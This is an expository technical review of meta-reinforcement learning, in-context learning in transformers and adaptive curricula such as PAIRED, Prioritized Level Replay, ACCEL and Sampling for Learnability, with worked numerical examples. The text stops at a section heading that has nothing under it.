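Algorithm Distillation, introduced by DeepMind researchers in 2022, trains an adaptive agent by imitation. The researchers first ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded each learning history from the first episode to the last. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from a long stretch of the preceding history. Because that stretch covers several episodes, the transformer can predict well only by reproducing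 the improvement from one episode to the next. On a new task, it continues to improve with its weights frozen. Its context, the recent history it receives as input, serves the same purpose as the hidden state in RL².

It matters that the transformer imitates a learner, because a learner's history contains at least some exploration. Ortega and colleagues show that imitating experts who already know the task leads to posterior sampling. An expert who knows which lever is good never pulls the informative one, so an agent cannot learn to pull it by imitating that expert.

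### Adapting to new rewards

All these methods depend on the rewards designers supply during training. Grigsby and colleagues point out that most meta-RL research still uses toy problems in which similar tasks are easy to generate. They note rare exceptions such as AdA, an agent DeepMind trained in a large space of game-like tasks. An agent may also fail to respond to a reward for something it never practised.

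To address this, Grigsby and colleagues combined meta-RL with zero-shot RL. They started from behaviour foundation models, which train without any rewards from the designer. Such a model learns a set of features φ(*s*) for each state *s*, and a policy that takes a vector *z* as an extra input and tries to maximise the made-up reward φ(*s*)·*z*. By training on many values of *z*, it learns many behaviours. When a real task supplies rewards *r<sub>i</sub>* in states *s<sub>i</sub>*, the agent looks for the *z* that fits them best:

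*z*\* = argmin<sub>*z*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − φ(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>)·*z*)²

The agent then adapts to a new objective by solving a small fitting problem, and a 2025 method lets it do this while collecting its own data. The resulting hybrid, MetaBFM, also infers the current dynamics from recent experience. Experimenters can set it to follow rewards as ordinary meta-RL does, to explore, or to choose its behaviour through *z*.

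In one experiment, MetaBFM and ordinary meta-RL trained on 10,000 variations of a simulated two-legged walker's body and the floor, with a single reward for walking forward. The tests used new variations, with rewards for walking backward, crouching, and walking in a crouch. Ordinary meta-RL failed to follow these new rewards. MetaBFM, choosing its behaviour through *z*, kept improving well beyond the two-episode lifetimes it had trained on. On forward walking, however, MetaBFM was noticeably weaker than ordinary meta-RL when it used *z*, and matched it only when set to follow rewards directly.

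Another limit is that fitting a new *z* seems to let an agent apply its existing skills to new goals, but not learn new skills. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM performed about as well as ordinary meta-RL on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out ones in both settings. It did learn to move the arm to hidden targets in all 50 environments, but this new objective required only movements it had already practised.

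## When does training produce an agent that adapts instead of one fixed behaviour?

Training on varied tasks can still favour a fixed behaviour if that behaviour gets more reward than adapting. For adapting to get more reward, the tasks must require different actions. If the left button gave the reward in both worlds of the two-button example, the agent would have nothing to find out. If the agent can recognise each task on sight, as it can with a maze, there must also be more tasks than it can memorise. The agent's lifetime must be long enough for it to benefit from what it discovers, and its memory must be large enough to store the discovery.

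### A button that always pays

A third button that always pays 0.6 illustrates the lifetime condition. The adaptive keep-or-switch agent ignores this button and earns an average total of *T* − 0.5 over *T* presses, because it wastes the first press half the time. A safe agent that always presses the third button gets 0.6*T*.

| Presses per lifetime | Adaptive agent | Safe agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
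| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

The safe agent earns more reward when a lifetime has only one press, and the adaptive agent earns more when it has two or more. The adaptive agent earns 0.1 less than the safe agent on the first press and 0.4 more on every later one. If the safe button gave a reward of *s* instead of 0.6, for any *s* between 0.5 and 1, the adaptive agent would earn more only when the number of presses, *T*, was greater than 0.5/(1 − *s*). With *s* = 0.95, for example, the two agents tie at 9.5 over ten presses. A trainer can therefore change which behaviour earns more by changing only the length of a lifetime.

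### When trained agents explore

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) tested whether this boundary holds for trained networks. The task had two levers, a safe one that always gave 0 and a risky one whose average reward was drawn anew for each lifetime from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation σ<sub>*p*</sub>. Individual rewards varied around that average with standard deviation σ<sub>*l*</sub>, so a larger σ<sub>*l*</sub> meant the agent needed more pulls to estimate the average.

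The best strategy is to pull the risky lever *n* times and then, for the rest of the lifetime, pull whichever lever looks better. Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best *n* for each combination of σ<sub>*p*</sub>, σ<sub>*l*</sub> and *T*. It was zero in a large region, for one of two reasons. If σ<sub>*p*</sub> is small, the risky lever is almost never better. If σ<sub>*l*</sub> is large, the risky lever may well be better, but the agent can't find this out in time to benefit.

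Without noise, one pull of the risky lever reveals its average exactly and lowers the expected reward by 1. With σ<sub>*p*</sub> = 2, the risky lever is better in 31% of lifetimes, and exploring is worthwhile if the lifetime has at least 4 pulls. With σ<sub>*p*</sub> = 1 the figures are 16% and 14 pulls, and with σ<sub>*p*</sub> = 0.5 they are 2% and 237 pulls.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks with RL² on a grid of these settings and counted how often each network pulled the risky lever when the safe one was better. The results matched the calculation: networks in one region explored and then chose a lever, while those in the other always pulled the safe lever, even in lifetimes when the risky one was better. Longer lifetimes enlarged the region where networks explored.

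Near the boundary, the outcome depended partly on chance. Of 1,000 networks trained from different starting weights in a setting where exploring was slightly better, some never touched the risky lever, while others learned to explore. These two strategies earn nearly the same reward there and intermediate ones earn less, so training can settle on either. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved similarly. A single training run near the boundary is therefore weak evidence about which strategy earns more reward.

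The same pattern appeared in a small grid world with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium-sized one was in one of five places, and the largest was in one of eleven more distant places. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to the start. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked to the smallest reward repeatedly. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium-sized reward, and those with the longest searched for the largest. Once these agents found it, they took a shorter route back to it, and they switched to the smallest reward when too little time remained for another long trip.

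These strategies did not transfer well to other lifetimes, and the reward per step fell as the difference between training and test lifetimes grew. Lange and Sprekeler note that robotics engineers want a controller to adapt quickly, before the robot damages itself. Training with short lifetimes encourages speed, but it also favours agents that explore too little or not at all.

### How training can get stuck on the safe choice

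Training may produce a fixed behaviour even when adapting would earn far more. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, gave agents 100 pulls on a set of levers. One lever always paid 0.5, while the others had average payouts that varied between lifetimes and were zero overall. Four of five RL² training runs produced agents that pulled only the guaranteed lever, for a total of 50. The average over the five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling, a hand-designed form of posterior sampling. When the guaranteed lever paid 0 instead, RL² learned to explore and did well.

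The buttons show how this can happen. An untrained network has not yet learned to use what it discovers. Suppose it tries left or right on the first press, and on each later press picks the rewarded button with probability *c*. Its expected total over *T* presses is 0.5 + *c*(*T* − 1). If *c* is 0.5, this is 0.5*T*, which is less than the safe button gives over any lifetime. Over ten presses, *c* has to exceed 0.61 for exploration to give a higher expected total than the safe button. Until then, training pushes the network towards the safe button, and a network that presses only the safe button gets no practice in using discoveries.

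Training can overcome this problem. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-lever task, the informative lever was also a poor choice for an agent that could not interpret its result, but RL² still learned to pull it first.

Norman and Clune avoid the problem by training two policies. One tries to get as much reward as possible in its own episode, using the record of earlier exploration. The other explores and is trained on how much reward the first policy gets afterwards, so an experiment that loses reward can still count as a success. After training, they test how many exploratory episodes to run before switching to the first policy. This method averaged 127.7 on the levers. In a maze where each visible goal might give 1 or −1, RL² and variBAD learned to spin on the spot and scored 0, while the two-policy method scored 0.47 out of a possible 0.64. But the exploring policy isn't penalised for its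 own losses, and Norman and Clune warn that a kitchen robot trained this way might endanger people while trying out a recipe.

### How many tasks are enough?

Supervised learning experiments give the network its examples, so it doesn't have to explore to find them, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the number of tasks. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, built tasks from images of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer received a sequence of images from one task, each followed by its correct label, and had to predict every label before seeing it.

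The network's behaviour passed through three phases as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it memorised them, so it labelled their images correctly from the start and did not improve with more examples. With more tasks, it improved as it saw more examples in a sequence, but only on training tasks, because it was using the examples to identify which of those tasks it was in. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks.

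The resulting skill was fairly general. After training only on scrambled digits and then seeing 99 examples of scrambled clothing images, the transformer labelled 62% of new ones correctly, compared with 51% for ordinary gradient descent on the same number of examples. On small colour photographs, the transformer labelled only 19% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

Memory size predicted success better than the number of weights did. A transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier example, while a recurrent network compresses them all into a hidden state of fixed size. An LSTM, which is a type of recurrent network, reached 25% on scrambled digits, compared with 74% for the transformer.

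More tasks also made it harder for learning to start. In one experiment, the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. More tasks lengthened this plateau, and some networks were still on it when training ended at 50,000 steps. Using the same label order in part of every training batch removed the plateau. The network first memorised this easy regularity and then went on to learn from examples in general.

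The figure of 8,192 applies to these tasks and networks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a simplified mathematical model trained on 10 prompts with ten-dimensional inputs memorised its data, and its error on new prompts rose. With 100 prompts, that error fell steadily. Inputs with more dimensions required a greater variety of prompts. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), experimenters sped up memorisation without affecting general learning, and delayed general learning without affecting memorisation, which suggests that the two develop through partly separate mechanisms.

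How different the tasks are can matter as much as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents simple linear tasks as points on a sphere and trains transformers on tasks from a cap around one pole. Transformers trained on a small cap failed outside it. When the cap extended to about 120 degrees from the pole, they could also solve tasks near the opposite pole, and this threshold hardly changed with the number of dimensions. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise finds that diversity can help networks generalise to regions with no training tasks. In its experiments, diversity also speeds up training, because the network first learns the structure shared by all tasks and then quickly learns their differences. So the plateau that Kirsch and colleagues found need not occur with every kind of diversity.

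### When memorising and adapting both work

Many training sets allow a network to succeed by either memorising or adapting. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built one from 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight labelled characters and a ninth to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the eight. In the basic version, every character kept the same label throughout training, so in bursty sequences the network could either memorise the label or copy it from the examples. The researchers tested the network on new characters with arbitrary labels, where only copying would work.

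Copying became more common with more bursty sequences, with more characters, and when each character had several possible labels, one of which applied throughout a given sequence. The correct label then depended on the sequence, much as the good button depends on the world, so memorisation alone was no longer enough to find it. Most networks favoured one strategy at the expense of the other. Networks learned both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequency roughly proportional to 1/rank, as with words in a language. They memorised the common characters and used the examples for unfamiliar ones.

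Recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the new characters, yet Lange and Sprekeler's recurrent agents adapted well. A likely reason is that a lever task requires only a running estimate of one average, while the character task requires comparing a new image with several stored ones.

Copying can also disappear as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran similar training for up to 50 million steps, compared with about 500,000 in the earlier experiments. The ability to use new labels rose, peaked and then declined as the network came to rely on memorised ones, even though every training sequence contained the answer. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the decline. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and L2 regularisation, which penalises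 large weights, appeared to prevent it. The experiments did not include large language models.

In a follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the network ends up with a hybrid of the two strategies. The hybrid competes with pure copying but shares some internal circuits with it, and copying could not emerge quickly without the hybrid. They also found a training setup in which copying persisted.

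In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) varied how often the correct labels changed during training and how reliable the examples they gave the networks were. They then tested whether networks followed examples that contradicted the current training labels or kept to those labels. Networks followed the examples when labels changed often and the examples were reliable, and generally relied on memorised labels when labels were stable. With perfectly reliable examples, networks kept using them even if the labels never changed, but training lasted only 50,000 steps, so this preference might have faded with longer training.

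Networks tended to learn the easier strategy first. Memorising the labels for 1,623 characters takes a long time, so networks began by copying. When Ku and colleagues reduced the number of characters to 100, networks memorised first and switched to copying later. A test partway through training may therefore detect a strategy that the network will soon stop using.

Simulations of evolving populations give some support to the comparison with evolution in that paper's title. *The forces at hand* (Le, 2026) modelled organisms whose traits were either inherited or left open for learning. In an unchanging environment, selection worked against open traits in all 132 runs, however easy social learning made them to learn. Selection favoured open traits once the environment changed often enough, and the easier they were to learn, the less often it had to change.

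### From predicting to acting

The supervised results are better evidence about how many tasks and how much memory are needed than about how long a lifetime should be. Unlike a network that predicts labels, which receives its examples regardless of its predictions, an agent has to gather its own information, often by giving up reward, and its mistakes affect what it sees next.

Some of the conditions that produce adaptation also apply to agents that learn from demonstrations. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to imitate expert play in the dungeon game MiniHack and in Procgen, then tested them on games absent from training. In one experiment, two transformers each received a single demonstration of a new MiniHack task. The one trained on "bursty" sequences, which contained several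 attempts at the same level, scored 0.78, and the one trained on single attempts scored −0.32. Bursty sequences, larger networks and more training tasks all helped, although the benefit of extra tasks levelled off after about eight.

Randomness in the game also helped. Without it, the correct play was identical to the demonstration, so the transformer only had to copy the demonstration. In some games, the transformer failed despite copying most of the expert's actions correctly, because a single mistake put it in a position from which it could not recover. This problem had no equivalent in the labelling experiments.

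These agents never had to explore, because an expert had already done so. Results are less encouraging for agents that must improve through their own attempts. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) reports no improvement from one attempt to the next on Procgen, although performance was better when the context included an earlier attempt at the same level. Such failures are hard to diagnose because, as *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) points out, tests of an agent's memory are easily confounded by its ability to explore and to work out which action earned a reward. An agent that keeps pressing the 0.6 button may have forgotten which other button gave a reward, or it may never have tried one.

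## How does a curriculum choose what to train on next?

In most of the experiments so far, the agent's tasks came from the same distribution throughout training. This wastes effort, because at any point the agent already solves some levels every time and has no chance on others. A curriculum can focus more of the training on the levels in between, if there is a way to find them.

If a designer can rank levels by difficulty, the rule for choosing the next one can be simple. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once to walk on slopes, stairs, obstacles and uneven ground. Each robot has a terrain type and a difficulty level, which for slopes runs from flat ground to an incline of 25 degrees. A robot that walks past the edge of its terrain starts its next episode on a harder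 one. The rule needs no tuning and almost no computation, but it relies on steeper slopes being harder. Mazes are more difficult to rank, since an extra wall may make no difference to the route or may cut off the goal.

### A teacher and a student

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed unsupervised environment design (UED), a framework for cases where nobody has labelled the levels by difficulty. The designer supplies an environment with some free parameters, such as the positions of the walls. A "teacher" algorithm sets these parameters to produce levels for the agent, called the "student", to train on. The teacher can take the student's current policy into account, so the levels can change as the student improves.

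Teachers differ in their utility *U*(π, ℓ), the value of giving level ℓ to a student with policy π. Domain randomisation is the case where *U* is constant, so the teacher picks levels at random. Random placement produces plenty of scattered walls but rarely a real maze, so the student hardly ever trains on one. If *U* instead measures the student's failure, the teacher can maximise it by walling off the goal, which makes the level impossible.

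Dennis and colleagues instead use regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the return the student gets:

Regret<sub>ℓ</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>(π′) − *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>(π)

Here *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>(π) is the expected return of policy π on level ℓ. If the goal is out of reach, the best policy and the student both score 0, so the regret is 0. The regret is also 0 on a level the student has mastered. The teacher therefore gains only by choosing levels on which some policy would do better than the student.

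In the two-button example, the best possible score is 10 in either world. The regret of the agent that always presses left is 0 in one world and 10 in the other. In both worlds, the coin-flipper's regret is 5 and the keep-or-switch agent's is 0.5. No agent can guarantee less than 0.5, because the first press is a guess. The agent with the smallest worst-case regret is therefore the one that adapts.

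### PAIRED

A teacher cannot calculate regret directly, because it does not know the best achievable return. The method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, PAIRED, estimates it with a second student. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist serves as a comparison. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The teacher, a neural network called the generator, builds a level. In a maze, it places the student, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks.
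2. Both students play several episodes on that level.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

Rewarding the students with regret made their training signal noisy because each student's reward then depended on the other's luck. In the maze experiments, students learned more complex behaviour when they trained on the environment's ordinary reward and only the generator trained on regret.

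PAIRED's rewards favour easy levels, although it has no rule for starting with them. A student that reaches the goal in these mazes earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). Suppose the protagonist fails on two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 10% of the allowed time and the other in 80%. The estimated regret is 0.91 on the first maze and 0.28 on the second. The generator earns most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the generator has to find a harder one.

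The generator also has to learn, and it can't learn from unsolvable levels. Dennis and colleagues tried a version in which the generator chose the contents of the grid one cell at a time. The mazes that students solved in this version had routes of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the standard version. The researchers suspect that the untrained generator produced mostly impossible mazes, so neither student could learn and the generator had no regret to learn from.

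### What the regret guarantee assumes

PAIRED comes with a theoretical guarantee about the trained student. Treat the generator and the antagonist as one player that tries to increase regret, and the protagonist as an opponent that tries to reduce it. One side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the generator and antagonist are together making the best possible response to the protagonist. Then the protagonist's policy is a minimax-regret policy, which means that it has the smallest possible worst-case regret:

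π ∈ argmin<sub>π</sub> max<sub>ℓ</sub> Regret<sub>ℓ</sub>(π)

A policy that minimises worst-case regret is useful when successes and failures earn clearly different rewards. Suppose every success earns between 75 and 100 and every failure between −1 and 0. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level never has a regret above 25, while a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 75 there. So if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, minimising the worst-case regret will select a policy that does.

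Maximising the average return does not have this property. In an example from the same paper, one policy earns 75 on each of five levels. Five other policies each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which differs for each policy. Domain randomisation favours these five because they average 80, but their worst-case regret is 100, compared with 25 for the reliable policy. The example requires the agent to settle on one policy. If it chose among those five at random before each episode, its expected return would be 80 on every level and its regret only 20, although it would still fail one time in five.

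Choosing the policy with the best worst-case return fails too. If one policy earns 0 on each of two levels and another earns 100 on one and −1 on the other, this rule selects the first, even though it achieves nothing on either level.

The guarantee applies only at equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents against each other may not converge. If the antagonist and generator don't coordinate, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs badly. The guarantee of success on every solvable level also requires that a single policy can solve them all. Finally, the guarantee covers only levels that the free parameters can produce, so if only wall positions vary in training, it doesn't cover slippery floors.

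Regret can also remain high on levels where the student has nothing left to learn. Suppose a level has two identical doors, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other ending the episode. A student that cannot tell them apart cannot guarantee a regret below 0.5, so a teacher that selects levels by regret may keep choosing such levels and neglect others on which the student could still improve. Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe this problem, which Michael Beukman and others had earlier called regret stagnation.

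### Replaying levels

A PAIRED generator adapts slowly because it changes only through gradual weight updates. It can also exploit accidental differences between the two students. On a car-racing task, it drifted towards simple tracks that happened to suit one of them, the antagonist.

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) avoids training a generator. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, let a program produce levels at random and put the intelligence into choosing which ones to repeat:

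1. At the start of each episode, decide at random whether to play a new level or replay an earlier one.
2. Play the level and train the student on the result.
3. Give the level a score based on how far the student's predictions of its own return were from what happened.
4. Rank all the levels seen so far by score, and use the ranking to choose which to replay.

The predictions come from a value function *V*(*s*), a network trained alongside the policy to estimate the return from state *s* onwards. Jiang and colleagues reason that these estimates are accurate on levels the student has mastered, where they predict success, and on levels far too hard for it, where they predict failure. The largest errors should come from levels the student has only begun to solve.

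The probability of replaying a level combines its score with the time since its last replay:

*P*<sub>replay</sub> = (1 − ρ)*P*<sub>score</sub> + ρ*P*<sub>stale</sub>

*P*<sub>score</sub> is proportional to (1/rank)<sup>1/β</sup>, so a smaller β concentrates training on the top of the ranking. *P*<sub>stale</sub> is proportional to the number of episodes since the level was last played. This second term is necessary because a level's score is based on the student's last attempt and may be out of date. For example, suppose three levels rank first, second and third and were last played 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.1. Their scores alone would give probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, and the staleness term changes these to 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22.

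The original PLR had no theoretical guarantee. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) supplied one in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* by treating PLR as a game with two teachers, one that produces random levels and one that selects levels with high regret. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share *p* of the training comes from the regret teacher, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium is at most 2(1 − *p*) above the smallest possible. When half of the training uses random levels, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1.

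The bound suggests that the student should stop training on the random levels. In the resulting method, robust PLR, the student plays new levels only so that they can be scored, and its weights are updated only on replayed levels. The student learns from less data, yet in the researchers' tests it transferred better to new mazes and racetracks. As with PAIRED, there is no proof that training reaches the equilibrium.

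Robust PLR also replaces the original score with an estimate of regret. Both of the usual estimates rely on the value function. The first uses the one-step prediction error

δ<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*V*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − *V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

which is positive when a step turns out better than the student expected. Positive value loss adds up these errors from each step onwards, replaces negative sums with zero, and averages over the episode:

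PVL = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*=0…*T*</sub> max( Σ<sub>*k*=*t*…*T*</sub> (γλ)<sup>*k*−*t*</sup> δ<sub>*k*</sub> , 0 )

Here *T* is the length of the episode, γ is the discount on later rewards, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much weight later errors receive. The other estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the predictions with the highest return *R*<sub>max</sub> that the student has ever achieved on the level:

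MaxMC = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*=0…*T*</sub> (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>))

This still underestimates the regret if the student has never found the best solution, so a solvable level that it has never solved looks much like an impossible one.

### Editing and evolving levels

PLR can select only from the levels that the random generator produces. When levels have more free parameters and the student improves, random levels at the right difficulty become rarer. An alternative is to modify levels that have already proved useful.

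An early example, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a separate controller for each course. New courses are variations of existing ones, with gaps, stumps or rougher ground. POET keeps a new course if some controller seems likely to learn it with further training, even if none can complete it yet. It also periodically tests controllers on each other's courses and replaces a course's current controller if another does better. These transfers proved essential. Controllers trained from scratch could not complete the hardest courses that POET solved, and neither could controllers that built up to them along a single path of increasing difficulty.

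POET needs a hand-set rule to keep the difficulty reasonable. For the walker, it accepts only courses with returns between 50 and 300. It also produces a collection of specialists, each trained for its own course, and requires a lot of computation.

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, combined the idea of evolving levels with robust PLR. Their method, ACCEL, trains a single student and uses estimated regret in place of POET's hand-set range:

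1. Start with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Choose a stored level with high estimated regret and train the student on it.
3. Make a few random edits to the level, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal.
4. Let the student play the edited level without training on it, and estimate its regret.
5. Store the edited level if its regret is high enough, and discard stored levels with low scores.

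ACCEL also continues to try some new random levels. It assumes that regret changes smoothly with small edits, so editing a useful level often produces another useful one. An edit can make a level that is slightly too hard or too easy more suitable, and it can also prevent memorisation. In three mazes edited from the same parent, the student's first view was similar, but the route to the goal led in different directions, so the student had to explore. Over many rounds, the stored levels became more complex even though ACCEL does not reward complexity. The assumption about small edits is weakest where adding one wall can make a maze impossible, which is why ACCEL tests each edited level before using it.

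Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, return to an explicit order of difficulty, but theirs has many branches, whereas the terrain ladder has a single line for each terrain type. Their method, PATH, treats levels as points in a graph whose arrows lead from easier levels to harder ones, for instance from a maze to the same maze with one more obstacle. The student follows many paths through the graph and moves to a harder level only when its average return on the current one reaches a threshold. ACCEL instead edits a level straight after replaying it, whether or not the student has mastered it. If the student fails for too long, PATH abandons that path and starts another. After exploring broadly in this way, PATH concentrates on the parts of the graph where positive value loss is high.

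### Learnability instead of regret

PLR, ACCEL and PATH all depend on regret estimates that may be badly wrong. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested these estimates on a simulated robot that navigates to a goal using distance sensors. The test used a student trained with PLR and 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the student never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC was slightly correlated with the student's success rate, but not with whether a level was at the edge of the student's ability. Positive value loss did a little better but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the student had already mastered.

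Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is at fault, and a simple calculation shows how it could be. Suppose a level gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the student's success rate is *p*. If γ and λ are both 1, so that there is no discounting, and the student predicts the same return *v* throughout the episode, positive value loss is 1 − *v* after a success and 0 after a failure, which averages *p*(1 − *v*). If the prediction is accurate, *v* equals *p* and the average is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest for levels that the student solves half the time. But if the student cannot tell levels apart and predicts 0.5 on all of them, the average is *p*/2, which is highest for levels it has mastered.

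The estimate can also err in the other direction. In 2026, Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined PLR on Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, PLR kept giving high priority to levels that the student rarely solved.

Rutherford and colleagues' own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), chooses levels using the student's measured success rate, *p*, instead of the value function. It scores each level by its learnability, *p*(1 − *p*). The factor *p* is the chance that the student will experience a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* is how much room it has to improve. The product is also the variance of an outcome scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it measures how inconsistent the student is. Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier shown that, in two simple settings, choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected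 improvement at each step.

| Success rate *p* | Regret if solvable, 1 − *p* | Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Regret ranks highest the level that the student almost never solves. Learnability gives that level the same score as one that is almost mastered, and gives the level in the middle a score about five times as high. Learnability is also 0 for an impossible level, so nobody has to identify impossible levels in advance. When Rutherford and colleagues removed the unsolvable levels and scored the rest by 1 − *p*, the student did about as well as with SFL. Without that filter, the student did poorly because impossible levels got the top score. This supports regret as a goal for the teacher, but also shows that the student's performance depends heavily on how well regret is estimated.

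With its default settings, SFL works like this:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on each for 2,000 steps, without training.
2. Calculate *p*(1 − *p*) for each level and store the 1,000 with the highest scores.
3. For the next 50 rounds of training, use batches of 256 levels, half from the store and half newly generated.
4. Replace the store with a new one and repeat.

The extra play takes little time in a fast simulator but could take much more elsewhere. A few attempts also give a poor estimate of a low success rate. A student that solves a level 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, which gives the level a score of 0.

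SFL suits only tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the outcome. If a coin toss decides a level, the success rate stays at 0.5 and the level keeps the maximum score, although there is nothing to learn. Measuring whether the student improves would avoid this. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) trains a teacher on such a signal. The teacher observes the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels and chooses the parameters of the next training level. Its reward is the total improvement in those scores, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven.

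The teacher has to wait for the student to train before it can learn whether a choice was good. Li and colleagues therefore also train a generative model to predict how a student's scores would change, and give the teacher these predictions as extra experience. They expect the initial effort to be worthwhile when the same teacher trains many students.

### Levels written as code

Most of these teachers adjust a short list of parameters, such as wall positions or the height of a stump. A language model can write a program that changes much more. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) applied this to Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through a series of floors. Each level is a Python program that can alter the map, the agent's starting equipment, the strength of its enemies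 and the goal. The same program produces a new layout every episode.

A cycle of level generation has four steps:

1. Choose a parent level that the student solves at least half the time, and whose existing offspring, if any, it solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these candidates, levels with higher learnability are more likely to be chosen.
2. Give the language model a description of the parent and the student's success rates, both on that level and on individual achievements in the full game. The model writes a description of a new level.
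3. Have the model turn the description into code.
4. Run the code briefly and discard it if it fails.

The student spends 20% of its training on the real game and the rest on new levels and old ones chosen for replay by their learnability. It also receives a large bonus for completing a level's goal. Without the bonus, students ignored the goal and collected the game's easy early rewards. This made the level look too hard and gave the language model inaccurate information about what the student could do.

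In one case, the student had learned to make iron armour on a level that provided workstations and plentiful materials nearby. The model then wrote a version of the level without this help and with a larger objective. Across training, the average success rate stayed close to 0.5.

After two billion steps, the student averaged a return of 48.55 on new Craftax worlds. The next best method, ordinary training with no curriculum, averaged 41.59. The student made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with at most 15% for the others, and defeated the gnome warrior, a late-game enemy, in 15%. No other method's student defeated it. The competing teachers, including PLR and SFL, could choose only among random seeds that changed the terrain, so part of the student's advantage comes from its teacher having a richer set of levels to choose from.

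Mitsides and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. When the model could set only the goal of each level, the return fell to 42.82. When it could write complete levels but had no information about the student or the parent level, the return was 41.12, no better than ordinary training. Choosing parent levels at random reduced the return only to 46.44, but success against the gnome warrior dropped to 0.6%. Smaller language models also produced less effective curricula, with returns of 45.88 and 44.38.

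The language model can rearrange Craftax and change many of its rules, but it cannot add mechanics that the game's engine does not support. A programmer must write a new interface to use the method in another game or simulator. The method still ranks levels by learnability, so a level that depends on luck can take up training time here too, although most goals in Craftax depend more on skill.

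## Do adaptive curricula beat plain random variation?

A teacher that chooses levels uses time and simulation steps to score them, which is worthwhile only if its students end up better than students trained on random levels. Large gains were reported in early experiments, but in later ones the results depended heavily on which random levels were used for comparison.

### The first results

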